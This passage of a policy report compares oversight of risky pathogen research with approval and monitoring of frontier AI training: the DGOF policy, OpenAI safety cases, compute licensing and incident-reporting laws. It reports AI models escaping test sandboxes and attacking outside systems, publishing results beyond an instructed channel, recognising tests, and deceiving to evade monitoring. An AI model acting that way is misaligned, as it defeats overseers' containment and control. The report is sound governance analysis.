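6. making people, animals or plants more susceptible to it
7. creating or rebuilding an eradicated or extinct agent.

Serious consequences can include harm to agriculture, trade or the environment, or a surge of patients that disrupts hospitals. The U.S. Government says it deliberately moved from using lists of agents to judging risk. *E. coli* and other unlisted organisms now fall within the rules if an experiment could make them dangerous enough.

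Projects that might produce one of the seven outcomes but do not meet the full definition count as "potential DGOF". Agencies can fund these only after a central board has reviewed them.

Screening begins with an *attestation*, a signed statement in which the lead scientist says whether the project is DGOF or potential DGOF. An official at the institution certifies the application under penalty of law. If the scientist thinks the project may be either, an institutional review entity helps analyze its risks and benefits before submission. The entity must have at least five members with relevant expertise and no conflicts of interest.

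The funding agency checks the attestation for every proposal it considers, including those that report no danger. If it wants to fund a potential DGOF project, the scientist and the institutional board prepare a full assessment and a risk plan, which must show how the team will avoid DGOF. Under P3CO, by contrast, HHS could approve an enhancement experiment if the laboratory took enough precautions.

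The assessment then goes to the central board, which the policy calls the independent third-party review body. A single board serves all federal agencies, so a scientist could not get a different interpretation by applying to another one. The board should give its advice within 90 days where practical, or within 30 days in urgent cases. The funding agency still makes the decision, as it did under P3CO. The board can also audit up to a quarter of negative attestations each year.

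A scientist or institution that breaks the rules can lose its current federal grants and become ineligible for federal life-science funding for up to five years. These penalties can apply to a false attestation or to a failure to recognize and report DGOF that arises unexpectedly. For a university that depends on NIH funding, losing grants for five years would be far more serious than losing one project.

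Institutions that receive federal life-science money must check all their life-science research, whoever pays for it, and report potential dangerous gain-of-function (DGOF) research each year, but the ban covers only federal funds. The government encourages but does not require institutions without federal funding to adopt similar procedures. According to the policy, stopping all DGOF research in the country would take legislation. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* identifies the same gap in rules for screening orders of synthetic DNA.

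Purely computational research is exempt from the ban unless it involves a foreign country or organization that the government considers a security concern. A scientist could use federal money to build software that designs new biological agents, and then use it to design one. The rules would apply once a proposal included plans to make the agent in a laboratory. The exemption spares much harmless modeling from review, but a dangerous design could circulate before anyone applied to build it. The White House has promised an interagency group to monitor work that combines biology and AI.

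### Putting the policy into effect

The policy set three main deadlines.

| Deadline | What had to happen | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| October 18, 2026 | Agencies establish the central board | Administrator's type announced, but no members named |
| November 17, 2026 | Agencies issue guidance to institutions, and officials list foreign entities of concern | No published guidance has come to light |
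| January 16, 2027 | Institutions set up their review entities, and agencies put the rules into grant terms | Not yet due |

ASPR has said that a federally funded research and development center (an organization that does research for the government under contract) will administer the board, and that more details will follow. Because the notice is undated, and agencies could have created the board or circulated guidance without announcing it, the public record does not show whether they met the first two deadlines.

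Delays directly affect some scientists, because the 2025 funding suspension stays in force until agencies have issued their guidance and the review system is in place. About 40 projects were still on hold when the policy came out, roughly half of them on tuberculosis, according to *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), an article carried by the Chinese news site 虎嗅网.

### Objections to the new rules

Some of the scientists who wanted tighter control are unhappy with the new U.S. policy. SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026) reports that they fear its vague wording will make the rules less clear. Marc Lipsitch, a Stanford epidemiologist who has long argued for stricter oversight, told reporters that the policy could prove too lax or too strict in practice.

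The new policy bans research with a "substantial risk" of a listed outcome but does not define how large a risk is substantial, although it defines "potential" as a likelihood that experts would consider more than trivial. An official who set the threshold for substantial risk at 10 percent would ban many experiments that one who set it at 50 percent would send to the board. Under a footnote, reviewers should also weigh the benefits of research that contributes to medical countermeasures, but the footnote does not specify whether a large enough benefit could exempt a project from the ban. GAO had found a similar problem in the P3CO framework, and the new policy only partly fixes it.

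Others object to the breadth of the ban. Gigi Gronvall, an immunologist and biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins University, sees it as an attempt to scare scientists away from infectious disease research in general. The suspended projects give her view some support. They include work on tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable, and, according to 虎嗅网, some antibody research with no direct connection to a pathogen.

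The American Society for Microbiology warned that shutting down such broad categories of research would make it harder to respond to outbreaks. Its chief strategy officer, Allen Segal, wanted the government to invest in safer facilities and training instead, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*.

The government replies that some experiments have risks that clearly outweigh their benefits and should not be done anywhere. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) praised the policy when it came out. The policy states that it does not prohibit developing essential medical products or defenses against biological weapons, and it excludes outcomes that experts consider possible but highly unlikely.

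Past results do not settle the argument over gain-of-function research. GAO reviewed literature on the research, mostly from 2019 to 2024, and interviewed eight experts. It found that scientists had learned from the research how pathogens infect people and spread, but there was no broad agreement on how far it had led directly to vaccines or treatments. None of the publications identified an outbreak that had definitely resulted from such work. Some raised the possibility that COVID-19 began with a laboratory accident, which one of the experts considered proven beyond a reasonable doubt.

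### A board with the final say

The Risky Research Review Act, which Senators Rand Paul and Gary Peters introduced in March 2025, would have a central board vote on whether an agency could fund a high-risk project. The Congressional Research Service describes the board's authority as final. The agency could not overrule the board, whereas agencies can overrule reviewers under both P3CO and the 2026 policy.

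The U.S. Senate's *Risky Research Review Act* (2025) would make the board an independent agency with nine members: an executive director, five life scientists, two national security experts and a biosafety expert. The bill would bar from membership anyone who has worked for the federal government in the previous three years. Members would have to disclose any involvement in high-risk research, and the president could remove them only for reasons such as neglect of duty or misconduct.

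The bill combines a list of named pathogens with a general definition of pathogens that could spread widely and cause serious disease. The board could add to the list by majority vote. This would let scientists check the obvious cases quickly and let the board deal with new ones.

A law would also be harder to undo. The White House issued its 2024 and 2026 policies within 26 months of each other, and a future president could replace the current one just as easily. However, the two senators' bill shares the main limitation of the existing rules, because the board would decide only on federal funding. Making the board's decisions binding would also make its mistakes more harmful, since an agency could reject bad advice from an advisory board but would have to obey a binding vote against a useful project.

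### The workload of false alarms

Any central board, whether its decisions are advisory or binding, depends on an earlier screen to pick out the projects it should examine. Dangerous proposals are rare, so most of the projects the board receives will be harmless, even if the screen is accurate.

Suppose funders screen 10,000 proposals in a year, 10 of which are dangerous, and the screen catches 90 percent of the dangerous proposals and wrongly flags 5 percent of the rest. These figures are invented, since nobody has published the accuracy of a real screen.

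| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| Harmless | about 500 | about 9,490 | 9,990 |
| All proposals | about 509 | about 9,491 | 10,000 |

Only 9 of the 509 flagged proposals are dangerous. If each full review took 40 hours of expert time, the board would need about 11 people working full time, and they would spend 98 percent of their hours on harmless projects. If each review took the full 90 days, the board would have about 125 open at once. By comparison, HHS reviewed four projects in total under P3CO.

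When vague wording sends reviewers 56 harmless projects for every dangerous one, they may start to expect the next to be harmless too, and about 500 teams have to write risk plans and wait. Scientists who fear a five-year funding ban have a reason to report borderline projects, but the prospect of a three-month delay is a reason not to.

Reducing false alarms would help the board far more than raising the detection rate. If the screen wrongly flagged 1 percent of harmless proposals instead of 5 percent, the board would receive about 109 cases instead of 509, and one in 12 would be dangerous. Raising the detection rate from 90 to 100 percent would add only one case, though it could be the most important one.

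A second screen before the full review would also cut the workload. If it were as accurate as the first, and its errors were independent of the first's, about 33 proposals would remain, 8 of them dangerous. The two screens together would miss about two of the original ten dangerous proposals, compared with one for a single screen. In practice the errors would probably overlap, because both sets of reviewers would rely on the same application and would miss any dangerous part the scientist had left out.

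## Approving AI projects and training runs before they begin

The federal ban on dangerous gain-of-function research exempts most purely computational work, and AI companies pay for their own training runs, so no American funder can stop a run by refusing a grant. Other institutions review AI work in advance or have proposed ways to do so. Stanford University withholds its own grants until a panel is satisfied, China requires ethics approval, OpenAI has drafted a procedure for its own training runs, and some researchers want governments to require licenses. All of these reviewers have to work from a plan, so the value of their reviews depends on how much they can predict from it.

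### What a training plan reveals

A plan for a training run sets out how much computing power the developer will use, on what data, and which behavior it will reward. From this the developer can forecast one quantity well. *Perplexity* measures how badly a model predicts text:

perplexity = exp( −(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ )

Here N is the number of words in a test text, and pᵢ is the probability the model gave to the actual word in position i. (In practice, models work with fragments of words.) A model that gives every correct word a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8, and a perfect predictor would have a perplexity of 1.

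Perplexity falls smoothly as developers add computing power, so they can predict a large model's perplexity from small runs. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes forecasting the logarithm of GPT-4's perplexity from runs that used at most one ten-thousandth as much computing power.

A plan gives reviewers a fair idea of how capable a model will be in general, but a much poorer idea of which dangerous things it will be able to do. They can't tell from a perplexity score whether it will be able to break into a network or help someone make a pathogen. The GPT-4 report describes a successful forecast of the model's results on a set of programming problems, but also a reasoning task on which models had been getting worse as they got larger, until GPT-4 reversed the trend. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) warns that new abilities can surprise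 even a model's developers and that future improvements may come in jumps.

### Stanford's Ethics and Society Review

In 2020, Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence began withholding grants from the university's researchers until they had satisfied a panel called the Ethics and Society Review. American universities already had boards to protect study participants, but under federal rules those boards should not consider the long-range effects of the knowledge a study produces.

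The institute first selects proposals on their merits. The successful applicants then write a statement describing how their work could harm society or particular groups and how they will prevent that harm. Faculty members from several disciplines read the statement and either clear the project or ask for changes.

*Ethics and society review* (Bernstein, Levi and colleagues, 2021) evaluates the first year, when the panel read 41 proposals. The panel asked for changes to all six large grants and 10 of the 35 smaller ones, and eventually cleared every project. The problems it raised most often included harm to minority groups, unrepresentative data and dual use.

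Of the researchers surveyed, 58 percent said the review had influenced the design of their project, and all were willing to go through it again. The sample was small, so the 95 percent confidence interval for the first figure runs from 37 to 77 percent. The researchers were also describing their own conduct to the people who ran the scheme. The survey is decent evidence that scientists will tolerate this kind of review. Because the panel never refused anyone, the first year does not show what would happen if it did.

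The panel mostly asks what a project is for and whom it might affect, and researchers can answer those questions reasonably well in a proposal. The panel's job has been easier than reviewing frontier AI would be, because university grants of this size don't pay for frontier training runs. A company that funds its own run has no grant to lose, but it could copy the design by making a team's computing budget depend on a panel's approval. The company's executives would then control both the budget and the panel.

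### China's two-stage ethics review

China's rules cover companies as well as universities. In 2023, the Ministry of Science and Technology and nine other bodies issued the *Measures for Science and Technology Ethics Review* (科技伦理审查办法), which took effect that December. An institution whose AI research touches on ethically sensitive areas must set up an ethics committee of at least seven people, including some outsiders. Researchers need the committee's approval before they begin.

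Seven listed activities also need a second review. Most of the list is about biology and medicine, but three items bear on AI:

- systems that merge people with machines and strongly affect behavior, emotions or health
- algorithms that can mobilize public opinion
- highly autonomous decision systems for uses that put safety or health at risk.

For projects that need a second review, a local authority or the ministry responsible for the sector convenes a group of experts. Members of the committee that carried out the first review can't take part. The arrangement resembles the Fink committee's plan for American biology.

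The authorities can skip the second review if the state already regulates the activity in another way and makes ethical compliance a condition. This exception could cover some of the most widely used AI services.

The list works well for systems with a single purpose. Engineers building software to drive a truck know that they are building a highly autonomous decision system. But the developers of a general-purpose model cannot rule out that it will be able to sway public opinion, so the second item covers either nearly every capable language model or only those whose developers admit to that aim. The list also omits models that could find flaws in software or help design a pathogen. In August 2025, China's industry ministry published draft ethics rules specifically for AI, which kept the second review for listed activities.

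### OpenAI's safety cases for training runs

A *safety case* is a structured, evidence-based argument that an activity is safe enough to go ahead. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines an AI safety case as an argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) suggests that governments might one day use safety cases to check whether companies are obeying the law.

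OpenAI wants to apply the idea earlier, to training. On September 28, 2026, during a pause in training its most capable models, it published guidelines on reinforcement learning, which rewards a model's successful attempts. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that structured safety documents "should be required before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning training run."

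The fullest account of the procedure comes from 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn. The training team first writes the case, which has to cover three kinds of safeguard:

- *Alignment training* should make the model less likely to learn bad behavior. The team checks its data and repairs faulty exercises in which a model could earn a high score by cheating. It also watches for signs that the model recognizes tests and changes its behavior to suit them.
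- *Containment* means running the model in a sandbox, a computing environment sealed off from other systems, and hiring or assigning people to try to break out of it.
- *Monitoring* should catch known kinds of misbehavior during the run.

Someone else then looks for weaknesses in the case, estimates the risk separately, and presents both in a dissenting report. The training team has to respond. After that, the case goes to senior leaders, each of whom can veto the run.

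| Who | Role | Independence from the training team |
|---|---|---|
| Training team | Writes the case and answers the dissent | None |
| Dissenting author | Attacks the case and estimates the risk separately | Did not write the case, but may be a close colleague |
| Head or vice president of research | Reviews the case and can veto the run | Answers for the run's success and its safety |
| Head of safety | Reviews the case and can veto the run | Has a different job but the same employer |
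| Chief scientist | Reviews the case and can veto the run | Helps to direct the company's research |
| Oversight bodies, such as the Safety and Security Committee | Can read the case | Sit above the training team, but have no veto in this procedure |
| Auditors | Get enough access to check the case's claims | Depends on who employs them |

卜 describes the dissenting author in words that can mean either another member of the training team or a member of another team. The difference is important because a colleague on the same team would know the run best but would also have the most to lose from a delay.

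A rule that lets any one leader stop a run is more cautious than a majority vote. However, the leaders would all read the same documents and work for the same company, and at least one would have conflicting duties. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI提出前沿AI训练安全指导原则* (2026), the senior managers in charge of a run, such as the head of research, should answer for its safety case and for any incident, and their performance reviews should reflect this. That gives them a reason to take the safety case seriously, but it also means that someone who wants the run to happen helps decide whether to allow it.

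American biosafety committees have the same weakness, and two episodes at OpenAI suggest that it matters in practice. The Straits Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026), a reprinted New York Times report, says that two employees emailed top executives about weak security months before OpenAI's models escaped from tests and attacked other organizations. The executives replied that the tests had to move as fast as possible to release the models on time. OpenAI says it is committed to safety and acts promptly on the problems people report.

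The other episode involved Jasmine Wang, co-lead of the safety case program, who was one of three safety researchers OpenAI dismissed in October 2026. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to the company's oversight bodies, Korbak, Wang and Balesni write that the dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to speak up. They want OpenAI to keep its promise to embed outside auditors. The Associated Press reported that OpenAI accused the three of breaking its rules on sensitive information and denied that the firings had to do with safety concerns. Whichever account is right, anyone who writes a dissenting report would be an employee the company can dismiss, and the guidelines would work better if that person had some protection.

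#### Approving the safeguards instead of the model

OpenAI's procedure avoids part of the prediction problem. Its reviewers don't have to list everything the model will learn to do, because the case is mainly about the safeguards. A sandbox that can contain a very capable model can also contain a weaker one, so the team doesn't need to know in advance which it will get.

The team still has to assume some upper limit on the model's ability to break out, and it may guess too low. eWeek reported in August 2026 that an unreleased OpenAI model had reached external systems during the company's cybersecurity tests. Under the guidelines, if somebody discovers a problem that undermines a safety case, such as a new security hole, the company should start a prepared plan to pause every run that depends on that case. Approval is therefore provisional, much like a mitigation plan that a university board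 reviews each year.

#### How much of this is in force

OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and admits that it is hard to make them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings new complexity. Engineers certifying a reactor can draw on decades of experience with similar reactors. In September the company was still putting the guidelines into practice and expected to change them. By November 18, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* reported that the company had introduced safety cases and that models had to pass one review before moving from research to staff use and another before release.

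No outsider can force OpenAI to follow the procedure. The risk assessments in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, its document for complying with California's frontier AI law and the EU's AI Act, apply to models it has deployed to the public and, in some cases, internally. They would not normally cover a plan for a new training run. The guidelines promise public reports on serious incidents but do not promise to publish the safety cases.

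### A proposal for shared thresholds

A company that delays a training run when its rivals do not may fall behind them. On November 30, 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed that all the leading developers accept the same limits. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* presents shared limits as a way to keep building more capable AI without people losing control of it.

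*People must remain in control of the future* (Downes, 2026), a short commentary, quotes two principles. The first is that there should be "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people", and the second is that developers should have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before they pass each capability threshold. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found that companies' existing safety policies include conditions for halting development, but each company wrote its own.

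OpenAI suggests perplexity, alongside other tests, as a measure of when a model has reached a threshold. Perplexity would suit a review before training because it is what developers can forecast best. A reviewer could estimate from the training plan whether a run would cross the threshold. Companies would have to measure perplexity on the same text and in the same way for their scores to be comparable. Reinforcement learning is a further difficulty because it can make a model much better at long tasks without making it any better at predicting text.

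Reviewers can use a threshold of this kind only to decide when to look more closely. They would still need a test of whether the safeguards are good enough. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted summary on ai-today.org, OpenAI wants the first check to assess how well people can monitor a model, but has not specified the first threshold or the evidence a developer would need to pass. It also remains undecided who would review that evidence and who could order a pause.

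Downes thinks the whole proposal is a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. That is a fair description of the current text, which would not stop any particular training run. But requiring developers to prove their safeguards first would be a real limit if somebody enforced it, so the criticism is harsh on the principle.

### What would trigger a license

A government could go further and make it illegal to begin a large training run without permission. It would first have to define which runs need a license, and most proposals start with computing power because the developer knows the amount in advance. The usual unit is the FLOP, a single arithmetic operation. For many language models, a common rule of thumb is:

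training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × words of training text

The parameters are the model's weights, and "words" again means fragments of words. If a company plans to train a model with 500 billion parameters on 40 trillion words of text, the run will take about 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

That would have put it just over the threshold in President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that companies planning to train a model above this threshold, 10²⁶ FLOP, had to notify the government, explain how they would reduce the hazards and share the results of safety tests. They did not need permission, and they could choose which tests to run. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The EU's AI Act has a lower threshold, 10²⁵ FLOP, and a developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross it. As under Biden's order, the developer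 can start training without waiting for an answer.

Toner and Fist examined these triggers after a series of expert workshops in 2023. They liked that computing power is easy to define and verify, and that a high threshold spares small developers. But they expected companies to find creative ways of counting if a strict rule depended on the total. American banks have to report transactions above $10,000, so many customers split large sums into smaller ones. The company in the example could similarly train on 30 trillion words, using 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP and staying below the threshold, then add the other 10 trillion later as a separate project. California's frontier AI law closes this gap by counting later training of the same model toward the total.

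A fixed threshold also becomes less accurate as methods improve. If better algorithms halve the computing power needed for a given ability, a run of 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP will produce what used to take 10²⁶. Some developers therefore track *effective compute*, which adjusts for such improvements. But an outside inspector can count chips and hours far more easily than measure how much a secret algorithm helps.

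The workshop participants suggested adding other triggers, such as a model's scores on tests of dangerous capabilities or its number of users. These are closer to what a regulator cares about, but nobody can measure them until the model exists, so a regulator cannot use them to decide whether training may begin. It could use them to decide whether a developer may continue, or whether the developer needs a license for its next model. Hastings-Woodhouse combines several triggers in a design for a government-run AI project. The project's technical teams would report at regular intervals, whenever effective compute had grown by a set factor, and whenever a model showed an ability on a list. As of 2025, OpenAI's safety framework called for new tests after every doubling of effective compute, Anthropic's after a fourfold increase and Google DeepMind's after a sixfold increase.

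In 2023 Toner and Fist thought it was too early to license training runs. Experts had not agreed on good safety practice, government agencies knew too little about AI, and a heavy regulatory burden might have pushed developers to build systems that escaped the rules. They preferred to start with a register, in which companies would securely report planned and finished models, the computing power involved and their safety precautions. By comparing planned models with finished ones, a regulator would learn how well plans predict results. Toner sat on OpenAI's board at the time, and staff from OpenAI and Microsoft gave the workshops technical advice.

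OpenAI has since asked for binding rules. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026), the company's head of global affairs, writes that AI laboratories "largely set their own rules" for the most serious risks, and calls on Congress to pass mandatory requirements based on capability. His list includes common tests, independent assessment, incident reports, and shared standards for when development should slow or stop, but not a license to train.

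### Legal obstacles in the United States

An American licensing law would have to survive a challenge under the First Amendment, which protects free speech. Courts are especially hostile to *prior restraint*, stopping speech in advance instead of punishing it afterwards. Mark and Scher (2025) ask in *Governing AI R&D* whether training or releasing a model counts as speech at all.

The closest precedent is *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of State*, a case from the 1990s. Daniel Bernstein had written an encryption program called Snuffle as an academic project, and the government's arms export rules required a license for it. A district court agreed with him that software could be speech. As Mark and Scher read the later ruling, the appeals court declined to extend this protection to object code, which is written for machines rather than people. The case never reached the Supreme Court, and it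 does not bind other courts.

They conclude from this that the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms behind a model but not its weights, which no human can read as an argument. They also think a licensing system would probably survive even if a court treated AI development as speech, because judges have allowed some permit systems that include proper procedural safeguards. Classifying AI research as secret would be much harder to defend, because the government would have to show that publication posed a direct, immediate and irreparable threat. Courts have not tested these arguments on a large AI model.

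The need for new legislation is a harder obstacle to overcome. The White House could ban federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research because it was deciding how agencies spend their own money, but AI companies train models with private money. Under the major questions doctrine, an agency needs clear authority from Congress to make decisions of great economic or political importance, and Mark and Scher expect courts to apply that rule to AI licenses.

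Congress could model the law on nuclear power licensing, where a company needs one permit to build a reactor and another license to run it. An AI developer would similarly need a permit to train a model and a license to put it into use. Regulators could examine the finished model before granting the license, so they would not have to predict everything from the training plan. That examination would protect the public from a bad release, but not from a model that escaped its sandbox during training.

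Even under a good law, regulators could struggle to keep up with AI. An agency usually has to publish a draft rule, collect comments and answer them before it can change a threshold. Mark and Scher consider the slowness of this process relative to AI progress the largest obstacle to licensing, and Toner and Fist wanted regulators to update their criteria regularly for the same reason. Congress could allow a faster procedure, but companies would then have less warning of changes and more grounds for complaint. Mark and Scher also advise Congress to define exactly when a developer becomes entitled to a license, because the government has to give people a fair hearing before taking away something they are entitled to.

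The president might not need Congress to limit private frontier training. The Defense Production Act lets the government direct scarce materials and services toward national defense, and Hastings-Woodhouse suggests that the government could in theory use it to claim so much computing power for its own AI project that private companies would have too little left for frontier training. Lawyers dispute whether the act allows this. The same proposal includes a board of technical experts who could forbid the project to train a new model, but Congress would have to pass a law to make the board's decisions binding.

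## Oversight while the work is under way

After approving a project, a reviewer still has to find out who joins the team, how the experiments change and what goes wrong. In the United States, a regulator keeps checking these things for as long as scientists work with the most dangerous pathogens. AI companies have mostly monitored their own projects, although two agreed in the autumn of 2026 to let outside evaluators work within their companies.

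### The Federal Select Agent Program

In 1996 Congress told the health department to list dangerous pathogens and toxins and to control their transfer between laboratories. According to *Application of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis Techniques for Informing Select Agent Designation*, Congress greatly strengthened these rules after the anthrax letters of 2001, partly by restricting who could access the listed agents. The CDC and the Department of Agriculture now run the program together, and its rules apply to any laboratory that holds a listed agent, whoever funds the research.

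Plague bacteria are on this list too. Before the microbiologist in the earlier example could store them, the university would have to register, naming the agents, the rooms, the planned work and everyone with access. Inspectors would visit the site, and the university could acquire the bacteria only after it received a certificate.

Review can take years. Of the 15 applications that the Federal Select Agent Program considered in 2024, two dated from 2019. The program approved one of these in 2024, and the applicant withdrew the other.

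Each person with access needs a security clearance, which lasts three years. The FBI searches electronic records for anything that legally disqualifies the person, such as a serious criminal conviction, illegal drug use or unlawful presence in the country. This search cannot reveal the intentions of someone with a clean record. At the end of 2024, 8,902 people had clearance. The program granted 4,210 approvals that year and turned away 18 people because of what the FBI found.

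Institutions usually have to renew their registration every three years, and inspectors can arrive unannounced in between. Inspectors carried out 196 inspections in 2024, when 230 institutions were registered. A registered laboratory also needs approval to change its plans, and it breaks federal regulations if it goes ahead without it. The program approved 960 amendments that year, more than half of which revised the description of a scientist's work. A university biosafety committee may never hear about such a change.

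Three kinds of experiment need separate permission. One is making a listed pathogen resistant to a drug when this could make the disease harder to control. In 2024 the program approved both requests it received, which were to produce botulinum toxin through genetic engineering.

Laboratories must report any theft, loss or release of a listed agent immediately. This duty also applies to unregistered hospital laboratories that find a listed agent in a patient's sample. If an institution breaks the rules, the program can suspend or revoke its registration, refer it for possible fines or alert the FBI. It can also monitor a voluntary correction plan. In 2024 the program did not suspend or revoke any registrations. One institution began a correction plan, and the program referred another to investigators over its inventory records.

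#### What the incident reports show

The program received 273 reports of releases in 2024, nine of losses and none of theft. Releases include needlesticks and bites from infected animals as well as escapes from the building. Of the 273 releases, 42 posed little or no risk of exposing anyone, and none made anyone ill. Eight of the nine losses were record-keeping problems, and in the ninth the laboratory recovered the missing material.

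Registered institutions sent 83 of the release reports. The other 190 came from unregistered institutions, such as clinical laboratories that had opened a sample before anyone knew what was in it. Unregistered institutions also accounted for 876 of the 945 people who received medical monitoring or treatment, so most known exposures happened outside the laboratories the program licenses. This is encouraging for licensing, but weak evidence that the rules prevent accidents, because people who know they are handling plague would take precautions anyway.

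According to the program, work with listed agents in regulated laboratories has caused no deaths among laboratory workers since 2003, and no reported illness among the general public. The statement leaves out workers who fell ill and recovered. It also depends heavily on what laboratories report, although inspectors can check their records.

The Federal Select Agent Program covers only the agents on its list. *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids* adds that its coverage of genetic material extends only to whole genomes, which leaves out shorter dangerous sequences. A lapse in federal funding also curtailed the program's work for 43 days in the fall of 2025, though it still sent 88 percent of that year's 164 inspection reports within its target of 30 business days (Federal Select Agent Program, 2026).

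#### The cost to research

*Pathogen Security* recounts that after the new laws came in, two scientists, Casadevall and Relman, warned that the laws could hinder work on treatments and vaccines and so leave the public more vulnerable to biological weapons. Dias, Reyes-Gonzalez and colleagues (2010) tested for such harm in *Effects of the USA PATRIOT Act and the 2002 Bioterrorism Preparedness Act on select agent research in the United States*. They counted papers published on anthrax bacteria and Ebola virus before and after 2002, tracked who wrote them, and used an unlisted bacterium, *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, for comparison.

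The field grew by most measures. More scientists published more papers, and more institutions collaborated. But authors also began leaving the field faster, which did not happen among the *Klebsiella* researchers, and each million dollars of federal research money produced far fewer papers. Dias and colleagues estimated that the cost of select agent research had risen two- to fivefold.

The rules probably caused only part of this large increase. The government also sharply increased biodefense funding during the same years, and a sudden increase can pay for new buildings and staff long before it produces papers. Some agencies also added stricter rules of their own. *The Impact of Regulations, Safety Considerations and Physical Limitations on Research Progress* gives the Department of Defense as an example.

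### What AI laws require before release

No American regulator registers AI training projects, vets their staff and inspects their premises in this way. The nearest equivalents are laws that require developers to describe their own precautions and report serious incidents.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. It covers developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, and its strictest requirements apply to those with annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish and follow a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, including risks from using their models internally. A risk is catastrophic if one incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage.

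The large developers must also send the California Office of Emergency Services a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they set. This is an advance on earlier practice, in which a company could use a powerful model for half a year without telling any government. But the companies write the summaries themselves, and SB 53 gives the office no power to inspect the models or question the staff. The public does not see the summaries because the act exempts them from California's public records law.

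As amended, New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, closely follows the California law. It gives developers less time to report incidents and creates an oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services. It takes effect on January 1, 2027.

The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI gives companies a way to show that they comply with the AI Act. Companies that sign its chapter on safety and security agree to assess their most capable models throughout development. They choose trigger points in advance, such as a certain amount of training compute or a wider group of users, and run lighter tests at each one. They must complete a full assessment before putting a model on the European market, which is also when the EU's AI Office receives a detailed report on it. A company could therefore use the model internally for months before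 the AI Office saw this report.

Under its Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI estimates the likelihood and severity of harm from weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control over a model. It says its method for assessing harmful manipulation is still at an early stage.

The rules on incidents differ more than the rules on planning.

| Rules | What triggers a report | Deadline | Who receives it |
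|---|---|---|---|
| Federal Select Agent Program | Any theft, loss or release of a listed agent | Immediately | The program, and law enforcement where appropriate |
| SB 53 | A "critical safety incident" | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | California Office of Emergency Services; in urgent cases, an authority such as the police |
| RAISE Act | A safety incident | 72 hours | New York State |
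| EU code of practice | A serious incident | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |

Biologists must report a needlestick even if it harmed nobody, but California's SB 53 sets a much higher threshold for reporting AI incidents. The theft of a model's weights or the loss of control of a model counts as a critical safety incident only if it leads to death or injury. A developer must report a model that deceives it to get around monitoring, even if no one is hurt, but only when the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. California will therefore receive few reports of near misses, which make up nearly all of the reports in biology.

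### Moving a model from research to staff use

In July 2026, OpenAI explained that its pre-deployment tests had missed the failures that made it suspend staff access to a model trained for long tasks because the tests had been designed for models that worked on shorter tasks and gave up sooner. In one case, the model was told to post its results only on the company's internal messaging system, but it also published them in a public software repository. OpenAI soon closed the posting, but it could not take back the result, which was harmless, because outsiders had already seen the method and used it to set a series of records in a public programming contest.

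OpenAI turned the failures into new tests. It also built a monitor that follows a whole sequence of actions, because each step could look acceptable even when the combined result was one nobody would have approved. It then replayed some of the earlier tasks with the new safeguards, which caught considerably more of the bad behavior. The company judged everything they missed to be minor. Staff regained limited access, and several weeks later the company had seen no serious evasion of the safeguards.

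OpenAI deserves credit for publishing all this, but the replay was a modest test because it used only a small set of tasks and, as the company noted, a model does not always repeat its misbehavior. When the monitor pauses a session, the employee who set the task reviews the alert and makes the final decision on whether the model continues. That employee knows better than anyone what the model should be doing, but has a conflict of interest because they also want the job finished.

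OpenAI set out a more formal system of safeguards in November 2026. A Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), describes three stages, with safety reviews between them that cover both the model and its safeguards.

| Stage | Who uses the model | Checks before the model enters this stage |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Researchers, in an isolated environment | A safety case for the training run |
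| Internal deployment | Staff, in their ordinary work | Tests of whether the model behaves as intended and how easily people can monitor it |
| External deployment | Customers and the public | More safety tests, a published report on the results and, for the most capable models, outside testing |

OpenAI treats the first move, into staff use, as a major change in risk. A model at this stage can reach the internet, the company's internal messages and its source code, so a mistake could affect the systems that OpenAI uses to build and run its other models. OpenAI's tests include replaying records of real programming sessions to see how the new model would have behaved. Afterward, OpenAI continues to monitor all of the model's activity.

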